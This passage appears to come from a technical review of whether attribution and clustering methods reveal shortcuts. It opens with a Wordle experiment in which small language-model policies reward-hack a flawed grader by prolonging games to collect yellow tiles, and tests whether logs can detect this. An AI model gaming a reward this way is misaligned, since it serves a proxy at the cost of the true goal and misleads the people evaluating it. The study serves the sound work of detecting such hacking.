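If records of past behaviour could identify exploitation, engineers could avoid some of these tests. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) describes a small experiment on this question, in which a language model with 0.5 billion parameters played Wordle. The player has up to six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The model could choose from only 156 words, so the experimenter could calculate the exact probability of every guess.

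The flawed reward gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones. The true score was higher when the model solved the game sooner. A policy counted as hacking if it had a higher flawed reward and a lower true score than a shared starting model.

The experimenter first tried to produce hacking with GRPO, but the hacking did not persist in any of the seven runs. In one run, the model began prolonging its games to collect points. Its games reached an average of six guesses, the maximum, then fell to 3.75 by the end of training, although the reward had not changed. A control run matters because an engineer who had introduced a new grader at the peak would have wrongly credited it with the improvement.

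The experimenter then made hacking policies by training the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. One of them solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but took longer, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. If the true score had counted only solved games, it would have risen.

The logs came from 2,000 games by an ordinary policy, A. To estimate how a new policy, B, would perform, the experimenter gave each logged game a weight:

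w = Πₜ p_B(aₜ)/p_A(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the guess at turn t, p_B is its probability under policy B, and p_A is its probability under the policy that produced the logs. If B makes very different guesses from A, a few games carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, as a share of the N logged games, measures this:

ESS = (Σw)²/(N Σw²)

The measure is 1 when four games have equal weight and 0.25 when one of the four carries all the weight. The experimenter treated estimates as unreliable when the measure fell below 0.05. The table also gives the share of each new policy's guesses that policy A would almost never make.

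| New policy | Change found by direct testing | Effective sample size | Unfamiliar guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | Little change | 0.64 | 5% |
| Real improvement | Reward and true score rose | 0.03 | 1% |
| Worse player | Reward and true score fell | 0.12 | 12% |
| Retracted hacking policy | Reward rose, true score about the same | 0.00 | 12% |
| Three hacking policies | Reward rose, true score fell | 0.00 | 15% to 16% |

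The effective sample size was zero for every hacking policy, but it was also below the threshold for the policy that really improved. It measures how far a policy has moved from A, and improvement can also move a policy far from A.

For a fairer comparison, the experimenter paired a hacking policy with a harmless one whose weights had similar variance, then tested six statistics from the logs. Four separated the two policies in the expected direction. To count as specific to hacking, a statistic also had to correlate clearly more strongly with the estimated gap between reward and true score than with the variance of the weights, and none did. The effective sample size came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 against the required 0.50, but the estimate of the gap relied on the same unstable weights. The experimenter could identify hacking only by running the policies and measuring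 their true scores.

The share of unfamiliar guesses looks more promising, since it was at most 5% for the harmless and improved policies and at least 15% for the hacking ones. However, it was 12% for the retracted policy, whose true score had hardly changed, so it may reflect unusual guesses more than damage. The experimenter also points out that an exploit might use only familiar guesses and that a good policy might prefer unfamiliar ones. The experiment tested neither case.

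The retracted policy also shows why it helps to repeat a test. Its true score at first seemed to fall by 0.051, enough to count as hacking. When the experimenter used the same secret words for every policy and trained two more models with the same recipe, the changes were −0.002 and +0.002.

This experiment was very small and used only one seed for the log analysis. All the hacking policies learned from scripted players that pursued the same flawed reward, so a policy that discovered an exploit by itself might leave different traces. The experiment also compared hacking only with harmless or unsuccessful changes, not with a dataset shortcut, so even a statistic that passed would not have shown whether to repair the grader or the data.

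## How reliable attribution and clustering are in image classifiers

Relevance maps and clusters help an engineer only if they correctly show what a network relies on. Image classifiers offer the best tests of this, because researchers can plant a cue in the training images, confirm that the network learned it, and check whether the maps or clusters reveal it. In these tests, maps usually highlighted a visible cue that the researchers already knew about, but they were much less useful for finding an unsuspected cue. Clustering worked consistently only for the simplest cue.

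### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out whether explanation methods would reveal a spurious correlation that the user doesn't already know about. They imagined an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

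They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In each case, they added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that had no cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured the share that switched to the cue's class. If adding the tag to 100 hand X-rays changes 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They classed a network as cue-reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class. This test doesn't use relevance maps, so it can serve as an independent check on them.

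They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

- **Known cue found** compares a cue-reliant network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
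- **Unknown cue missed** compares the maps of a cue-reliant network and a normal one for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because an engineer who sees only such images would notice nothing unusual.
- **False alarm** compares the maps of the same two networks for images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network then also appears to rely on the cue.

The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network.

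| Method | Known cue found | Unknown cue missed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. The normal network's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag, even though adding the tag rarely changed that network's answers. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to edit the image and test the network, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the copyright tag onto a picture of a car.

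The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. For three of the methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two networks' maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods would not reveal an unknown tag. This is reasonable, because the engineer has no normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag. But the scores add little to the argument, because two normal networks might also produce different maps, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the cue.

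The methods did badly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it. The known-cue score fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen subset of participants about possible cues. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores.

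Concept scores came from a method called TCAV. An engineer supplies images that contain a chosen concept, such as stripes, and TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. The score measures how much the network's output for a class depends on movement in that direction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Cue-reliant model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Cue-reliant model, warned |
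|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the cue-reliant model. People who weren't warned rated that model 3 when they saw any explanation and 4 when they saw only predictions, so the other explanations had some effect. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and showing influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much.

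Concept scores also require the engineer to name the cue in advance. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only legitimate concepts, such as the parts of the hand a radiologist would examine, the scores did not reveal that a network relied on the tag. They also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

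The study did not test LRP or SpRAy. This omission matters most for SpRAy, because the study's unknown-cue measure assumes that the engineer has only images without the cue. SpRAy examines a whole class of images, which would include the tagged X-rays if the engineer had the training data. The results therefore apply more to an engineer who receives a finished network without its data than to one who can cluster the training images. The false alarms would still be a concern, since SpRAy could form a cluster around a tag that the network doesn't use.

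In an earlier user study that Adebayo and colleagues cite, LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its answers on new images.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations might contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people can't recognise it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which takes one explanation and predicts whether the network being explained relies on a cue.

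They used simple synthetic pictures of shapes and three cues: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise across the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 networks to rely on it and 100 not to. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on those from the other 30 of each kind. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

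In one set of results, heat maps scored 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. They also scored between 0.84 and 0.90 on images from the cue's class that didn't contain the cue. An engineer is least likely to notice anything in this situation, but the maps still contained a lot of information about the network's reliance on the cue.

This is good evidence that the maps differ systematically, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to find an unknown cue. The second classifier needs explanations from many networks already labelled as cue-reliant or normal, and Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested it on the same cue. An engineer who could collect these would already know what to look for. A detector trained on tags and stripes would be much more useful if it could also recognise reliance on blur. The pictures were also far simpler than X-rays or a robot's camera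 images.

### Replacing learned weights with random ones

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't need a planted cue. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checks whether the network's relevance maps change. If a map stays the same, it seems not to depend on what those layers learned. Guided backpropagation and LRP both do poorly on this test.

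That could be a serious problem for anyone using LRP to find shortcuts. Guided backpropagation also had the worst score for missing unknown cues in hand X-rays, at 0.75, because its maps looked much the same for cue-reliant and normal networks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended these methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, so they were not neutral. The team replaced parts of images with blurred patches and measured how well each method's maps matched the changes in the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This ranking was very different from the one produced by the randomization test.

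Part of the reason is that the randomisation check usually compares maps using SSIM. For two matching patches, A and B, this is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If a method produces random noise, the covariance between its maps is about zero, so the second factor is small. The maps then appear to have changed completely, and the method passes the check without explaining anything. Gradients in common image networks resemble noise, so gradient methods may do well partly for this reason.

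The constants can also have the opposite effect. If the maps vary little compared with C₂, the second factor is close to 1 whether or not the maps are related. This may be why Cardozo and colleagues, using the earlier measures, found that random heat maps scored 0.965 for finding a known cue, while Adebayo and colleagues found values below 0.005 for natural images. Comparing methods within one study is therefore safer than applying the same thresholds everywhere.

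Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should sometimes change little after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use the lake, whatever their weights, so it should have little relevance both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, a common network, randomising a single late layer left the scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original ones, because the network has connections that bypass each layer. Since the network barely changed, an accurate map should stay close to the original.

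Binder and colleagues reported further problems with the check. Integrated gradients failed the check when the comparison ignored whether relevance was positive or negative, but passed when the comparison kept the signs. Results also varied with the task and the network.

The reply argues convincingly against using the randomisation check to rank methods. It doesn't show that LRP is accurate in general, because the blurred patches also create unusual images, and a network may respond to those differently than it normally would.

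### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that any attribution method that is both complete and linear, as some widely used ones are, can be no better than guessing at identifying how a network responds to a feature. Completeness means the same as it does for integrated gradients, except that the baseline can be a set of inputs whose outputs are averaged.

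An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary within a range around its current value, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the engineer is asking about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this last condition.

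Suppose an engineer uses attributions to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a watermark. The test's sensitivity is its probability of flagging a network that does respond, and its specificity is its probability of clearing one that doesn't, each taken over the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flagging networks by coin flip gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and flagging every network gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No test that uses only the attributions can guarantee anything better.

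An example shows why. Suppose a watermark's opacity is 0.9 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Network A's score rises from 0 to 1 as the opacity goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Network B's score stays at 0 until the opacity reaches 0.8, then rises steeply, passing through 1 at 0.9. Completeness gives the watermark an attribution of 1 in both networks, but making it slightly fainter lowers only network B's score. The proof generalises this by changing a network's behaviour far from the input to produce any chosen attribution, while leaving its behaviour near the input unchanged.

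The theorem is less damaging for shortcut detection than it may sound, because an engineer looking for a shortcut usually wants to know what would happen without the cue, not with a slightly fainter one. Removing the watermark completely would lower the score by 1 in both networks, as the attribution indicates. Attribution also matches the effect of removing the cue in any model that adds up separate functions of its features, provided the baseline is the input with the cue removed. The models in the proof add up their features in this way near the input.

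When features interact, though, attributions can also be wrong about the effect of removing a feature. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example of min(x₁, x₂), an input that received no credit was still indispensable.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, since the worst case might be rare. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. On the images, every method tested, including simple gradients, was close to random guessing. However, they treated each pixel as a separate feature and asked how the output responded when that pixel changed by up to 10% of its range. A tag covers many pixels, and an engineer would normally remove all of them together, so these results don't show that the maps would miss a tag.

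### Whether the theorem covers LRP

LRP doesn't meet the theorem's definition of completeness, which requires that, for every baseline, relevance values add up to the difference between the network's output and the baseline's average output. LRP's values add up to the output itself, so the two totals agree only if the baseline's average output is zero. The theorem also assumes that attributions depend only on the function a network computes, but LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

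In a ReLU network without biases, the basic LRP rule gives the same map as integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline, a method the theorem does cover. But doubling every pixel value doubles such a network's output, so these networks are too restricted to satisfy the theorem's assumption about rich models.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover LRP, but this doesn't show that LRP is reliable. A similar theorem might hold for it, and its attributions still need checking against how the classifier's output changes when someone edits the image.

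Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on many altered inputs instead. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the engineer wants to know whether it changes by at least ε within a distance δ. With n random tests of one feature, they can achieve perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five tests give a sensitivity of 92%. Varying ten pixels independently takes roughly 20,000 tests to exceed 90%. Direct testing therefore takes few tests when the engineer already suspects a particular cue and many when they have to search for one. Maps could still help narrow the search, even if direct tests should settle the question.

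Shortcuts form when features are correlated, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the correlation is strong. The proof, which the software Lean has checked, relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. Two networks might have the same accuracy while one relies mostly on the tag and the other mostly on the bone. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, so it can't be stable. An engineer diagnosing one trained network can give up stability, but should compute new maps after retraining because the new network may rely on something else.

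### Clustering nine datasets with rare exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy much more directly. They wanted it to label every training image by whether it contained a cue, because many methods for correcting a network need such labels.

The study used nine versions of five image collections, each with two classes and one cue. Four of the collections had a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images, so each of the two exceptional groups made up 1% of the data. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the cue and only 2% of the other did, which left one exceptional group of 1%. The fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, was too small to resample, and its smallest group made up 7.8%.

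Each resampled version had only 1,000 images for training and validation, so a group making up 1% of them had eight training images and two validation images.

The networks learned the cues thoroughly. On the symmetric version of the simplest collection, one network scored 97.5% on validation images, which had the same imbalance as the training images, but 51.1%, about chance, on a balanced test.

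The table gives the results of clustering. For each group that SpRAy identified, accuracy is the share of images with the correct cue label.

| Task | Cue | Versions with usable labels | Accuracy within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square bright or dark? | Brightness of the background | Both | 81.8% to 100% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | Symmetric only | 20.0% to 99.4% |
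| Is the person blond? | Gender | Neither | None |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from each hospital's equipment | Asymmetric only | 64.5% to 99.8% |
| Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | The only version | 63.4% to 96.5% |

One sentence in the paper lists the symmetric version of the smiling task as unusable, but the results tables and later discussion show that the asymmetric version was the unusable one.

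SpRAy thus produced usable labels for five of the nine versions, but the labels were nearly perfect only for the squares. The watermark result is surprising because Lapuschkin and colleagues had used SpRAy to find a copyright tag. But their tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every face and varied its opacity, and only ten of the 500 faces in each class were exceptions to the pattern.

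SpRAy's 20% precision is too low for labelling data, but it might be enough to make an engineer suspect the watermark is a cue. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the strong-watermark group, and only six of them had a strong watermark. Those six were 60% of the ten such faces in the class. One in five faces in the group had a strong watermark, compared with one in 50 unsmiling faces overall.

The labels also depended on a lot of human judgement. Delzer and Bender plotted the maps as points in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, after the four automatic clustering methods they tried, including k-means, almost never produced usable labels. Only DBSCAN, which finds dense regions of points, occasionally did well. They suspect the methods worked poorly because the groups differed so much in size.

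Different plots of the same data could suggest different numbers of strategies. One plotting method separated the groups sharply but often split the largest group into several pieces, while another showed a more gradual change from weak cues to strong ones. An intermediate layer of the network worked best for the squares, but layers near the output usually worked best for the other usable datasets. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

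A convincing heat map didn't guarantee a useful cluster either. For the faces, maps that people could easily interpret often failed to separate the groups, while less attractive maps of the squares worked well. Clustering seemed to work when images with the same cue had similar maps that differed from the rest.

### Clusters around something else

SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a feature that the researchers hadn't planted. In the symmetric version of the cancer data, it found a few images with a black bar across part of the picture. In the hair-colour data, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

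Delzer and Bender treat these as failures to find the intended cue, which is correct for labelling purposes, but they could also be cues the network really used. The black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so learning it would have helped the network classify them. The background colour may also have correlated with blond hair in the small sample. Neither feature was labelled, and the researchers did not investigate further. They could have tested the bar by adding it to images of cancerous tissue and checking whether the network's predictions changed.

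One suspicious cluster may not account for all of a network's mistakes. The black bar stood out more than the hospital's colour cast, but the colour cast was the stronger cue in the data as a whole. Removing only the bar would have left most of the problem in place.

### Using explanations to correct a network

Explanation methods did better when Delzer and Bender used them to correct the networks. They compared three methods that use explanations with two that don't:

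- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and trains the network to be less sensitive to it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** alters an image just enough to change the network's answer. If only the cue has changed, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label.
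- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight in training to the groups on which the network does worst.

The table gives averages calculated from their results. Each underlying score is the network's mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. CFKD doesn't need cue labels, so its score on the five versions is the same in both columns.

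| Method | Nine versions, true labels | Five versions, true labels | Five versions, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

All three explanation-based methods had higher averages than the alternatives, and one of them was best on eight of the nine versions. P-ClArC improved the network in every experiment, even with SpRAy's imperfect labels. Such labels can therefore be good enough to help repair a network, although RR-ClArC lowered the follicle network's accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8% when it used them.

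The comparison somewhat favoured the explanation-based methods. Deep feature reweighting normally uses images that the network hasn't trained on, but Delzer and Bender reused training images because they had so few. Most of the networks already classified those images perfectly, which left little error to correct. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, and CFKD used a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert.

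CFKD uses neither attribution nor clustering, so its success is also not evidence that either works. It changes the image, observes the network's answer, and relies on an expert to decide whether the change should have mattered. It brought no improvement on the asymmetric cancer data. Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, partly because judging the altered tissue images would have required medical expertise.

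## How reliable attribution is in policies and reward models

Researchers usually test attribution on policies and graders by taking a trained model and checking whether its relevance maps predict what happens when they change the input, the network or the task. They rarely plant a cue first, although they do so with image classifiers. The results are mixed at best. In navigation models, the maps barely predicted the effect of editing the image. In two reward models, the layers that seemed to contribute most to the score were not the ones that affected it most when altered.

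### Stories about game-playing agents

The problem is older than vision-language policies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used relevance maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

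Atrey and colleagues cast doubt on the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel in the brick wall. Attribution maps seem to support the claim because they are often bright around the tunnel. To test it, they moved the bricks sideways in a version of the game whose state they could edit. Unlike blurring part of the screen, this produces a picture that the game could show. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the relevance should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right.

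The map may still have been accurate. An agent that had learned to use tunnels only where they usually form would respond differently to a tunnel elsewhere, and its map should reflect that. The mistake was to infer a general skill from a few frames. The experiment also used a different agent and different attribution methods than Lapuschkin and colleagues did, so it doesn't refute their account of how relevance shifted as their Breakout agent learned.

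### Landmarks in navigation models

A navigation policy follows instructions such as "turn left at the piano", so a natural test of its attribution maps is whether they highlight the piano. The audit *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (November 2026) applied this test to eight models on 7,228 samples. Each sample has an instruction, the current camera view, four earlier views, the outline of one object named in the instruction, and a reference action.

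The researchers computed attribution in three ways. The first used attention, meaning how strongly the parts of the model that produce the action attend to each piece of the image. The second used the absolute value of the gradient of the action's score with respect to the attention weights, and the third multiplied the two. For six models, they made separate maps for the current view, the earlier views and both together. The other two models use only the current view, so there were 60 combinations of model, view and method.

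A map counted as localising the landmark if the relevance inside the object's outline ranked in the top 5% when compared with copies of the outline moved elsewhere in the image. A map unrelated to the landmark would pass about 5% of the time, but the actual rates ranged from 11.4% to 65.4%. The maps therefore favoured landmarks, although this could partly be because objects attract more relevance than bare walls and floors.

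Localisation was almost unrelated to whether the model chose an acceptable action. Localisation rates for acceptable and unacceptable actions never differed by more than five percentage points, and the rate was lower for acceptable actions in 32 of the 60 combinations. Only two combinations showed a statistically supported positive link, both for the gradient maps of the StreamVLN model.

The maps may still be accurate despite this result. A robot in a corridor can correctly walk straight ahead without using the sofa the instruction mentions, and an accurate map would then show little relevance on the sofa. But the result does mean that an engineer can't use such a map to judge whether an action was sound, or assume that a correct action depended on the landmark.

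The disagreement between methods is harder to excuse. For Uni-NaVid, the gradient maps localised the landmark slightly more often when the action was acceptable, while the other two methods gave the opposite result. This held for all three sets of views. The differences are small, so some of their signs may be due to chance, and all three methods agreed for StreamVLN. But an engineer who had tried only one method on Uni-NaVid would not have known that another would reverse the conclusion.

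The researchers also edited the images. They replaced the landmark's pixels with the average colour of the rest of the frame, then did the same to a patch of identical shape elsewhere. They ran this test in 23 configurations, because one model has two kinds of output. Blanking the whole frame changed the output in all 23, so the models were using their cameras. In only six configurations, editing the landmark had a clearly larger effect than editing the other patch. The edit can leave the object's outline visible, so the test may understate how much the models use landmarks.

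The most direct test of the maps is whether these landmark edits have larger effects in samples where the maps give the landmark more relevance. The rank correlation between relevance and edit effect was positive in all 23 configurations but very weak, ranging from 0.016 to 0.182 with a median of 0.047. Noise in the effect of single edits lowers the correlation, but a median this low means the maps have almost no practical value for predicting which edits matter. The comparison covers only attention multiplied by gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, which the audit did not test, might do better.

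### Maps that follow the stages of a route

Part of the difficulty may be that the relevant evidence changes along the route. If a robot has to walk past a pool table and then stop at a television, the pool table should no longer matter once the robot has passed it. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, found that an existing method's attribution maps hardly reflected such changes. Maps from different stages of a route were 96.8% similar on average.

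Their own method, from October 2026, starts with attention multiplied by its gradient, calculated for every pairing of an instruction word with a patch of the image. It then estimates which part of the instruction each view relates to. If the instruction has L words and p(i) is the share of a view's relevance that goes with word i, the view's stage is

μ = Σᵢ p(i) (i − 1)/(L − 1)

A view related only to the first word has a stage of 0, and one related only to the last word has a stage of 1. Earlier views have more influence on the current map when their stage is close to the current view's. With the researchers' settings, an earlier view at the same stage counts about 11 times as much as one that is 0.6 away. This weighting lowered the similarity between stages to 57.4%.

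Maps that change more are not necessarily more accurate, so the researchers also tested faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted regions affect the chosen action. They masked the most relevant regions, measured how much the log-probability of the action fell, and subtracted the average fall from masking random regions. Suppose the best regions lower the action's probability from 0.80 to 0.40 and random ones lower it to 0.70. The score is then

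ln(0.80/0.40) − ln(0.80/0.70) = 0.56

Subtracting the effect of random masks matters because any mask can disturb a policy. On R2R, a standard set of navigation instructions, the stage-aware maps scored 0.320, and Grad-CAM, an older method that weights internal image features by their gradients, scored 0.177. If these are natural logarithms, masking the regions highlighted by the stage-aware maps left the action's probability about 27% lower than random masking did, compared with 16% lower for Grad-CAM. On RxR, another set of instructions, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.285 and 0.278.

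The maps could also miss a shortcut. They count only attention from instruction words to the image, so a wall colour that influences the action by another route would not appear. The study's other main measure scores maps higher for highlighting things related to the instruction. This is a poor standard for finding shortcuts, since an accurate map of a policy that ignores its instruction should highlight something else.

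Yao, Ding and colleagues also used the maps to explain some failures. One robot should have passed a stove on its way to the dining room but turned towards the stove instead, and the map showed more weight on the word "stove" than on "passing by". They concluded that the model had neglected the action phrase. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the wording, so it has the same weakness as most of the claims about Atari agents.

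### Rerunning the whole task

The navigation tests measure how an edit changes the next output, which can be misleading for a robot. Blanking the wrist camera might barely change the next movement but leave the gripper two centimetres off, so that it misses the cup. Or it might change the next movement a lot, but the robot then corrects itself and succeeds. A closed-loop test avoids this problem by letting the robot carry out its changed movements, as Agrawal and colleagues did, and checking whether it completes the task.

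Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, built an attribution method on this principle and tested it on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, has four inputs: an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's body state and the instruction. The method works in four steps:

1. Record one successful attempt and divide it into phases wherever the robot's movements change noticeably. Most tasks have four or five phases.
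2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block. A task with five phases has 20 blocks.
3. Rerun the task from the same starting position with some blocks replaced. An average image replaces a camera view, an average state replaces the body state, and an empty string replaces the instruction.
4. Calculate each block's average effect on success as the method restores the blocks in different random orders.

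The average in the last step is a Shapley value. Suppose the robot never succeeds with neither the wrist camera nor the instruction, succeeds 20% of the time with only the camera, 10% with only the instruction, and 90% with both. Restoring the camera adds 20 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 50 points. The instruction's value is 40, and the two add up to 90. With 20 blocks there are more than a million possible combinations, so Kim and Park sampled 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 reruns per task.

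To test the rankings, they replaced the top one to five blocks and measured how much success the robot lost. The deletion score summarises this loss, so a higher score means the method picked blocks that mattered more. They also kept only the top blocks and measured how much success remained.

| Ranking method | Reruns the task | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | Yes | 0.810 | 0.104 |
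| Shapley values within one phase at a time | Yes | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Replace one block at a time | Yes | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the next action | No | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | No | 0.278 | 0.005 |

In the deletion test, IMPACT-VLA was clearly better than ranking blocks by the change in the next action, but not clearly better than the other two methods that rerun the task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rerunning the task, and little from IMPACT-VLA's more elaborate averaging. The comparison also favours the three methods that rerun the task, because they choose blocks by how much replacing them affects success, and the test measures almost the same thing.

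Kim and Park also found direct evidence that errors accumulate and that robots can compensate for them. In one group of cases, replacing an early input moved the arm an average of 2.4 cm from its original path at first and 10.5 cm later. In these cases, a later input often helped the robot succeed even though the arm never returned to its original path. A test that only compared movements would have counted these cases as serious disruptions.

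Inputs can also substitute for each other. Among pairs of blocks that seemed to overlap this way, restoring the later block raised success by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier block was intact and by 8.2 points when it was missing. An engineer who removed one input at a time could easily conclude that neither mattered much.

IMPACT-VLA can't find a camera-angle shortcut by itself. It replaces an entire camera view, so it could show that the external camera was essential in the first phase, but not whether the robot was using the cup or the background. The study covers one policy in simulation. Every analysis starts from a successful attempt, but shortcuts are easiest to see in failures. An engineer could still use it to find the decisive phase, then change a suspected cue in that phase.

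### Maps of chat models

The evidence for chat models is somewhat better. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of map on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They removed pixels, starting with those each map ranked most relevant, and measured how probable the original response remained under the model, on a scale where the intact image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. A lower score means the response depended more on the pixels removed. The table shows the results on three image collections with 30% of the pixels removed.

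| Map | COCO Caption | OpenPSG | GranDf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 78.3 | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 68.7 | 66.6 |
| AttnLRP | 52.9 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Gong and colleagues | 50.3 | 49.1 | 49.2 |

AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, did much better than raw attention on all three. This is some of the most useful evidence for applying relevance propagation to vision-language policies, and it supports the advice not to treat attention weights as attribution. But the comparison has no baseline of randomly chosen pixels, so it's unclear how much of each fall comes from damaging the picture in general. It also shows only that the maps found influential pixels, not that an engineer could recognise a cue in them.

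None of these studies clusters the relevance maps of a vision-language policy, so they don't show whether clusters would separate a policy's strategies or just its tasks and stages. Clustering has worked on image classifiers, Atari agents and, in GRIFT, the gradients of text-only models. The navigation results suggest that it would be harder on a policy's relevance maps, because maps from different stages of a route were 96.8% alike, which leaves few differences to group them by.

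### Early attempts to explain learned rewards

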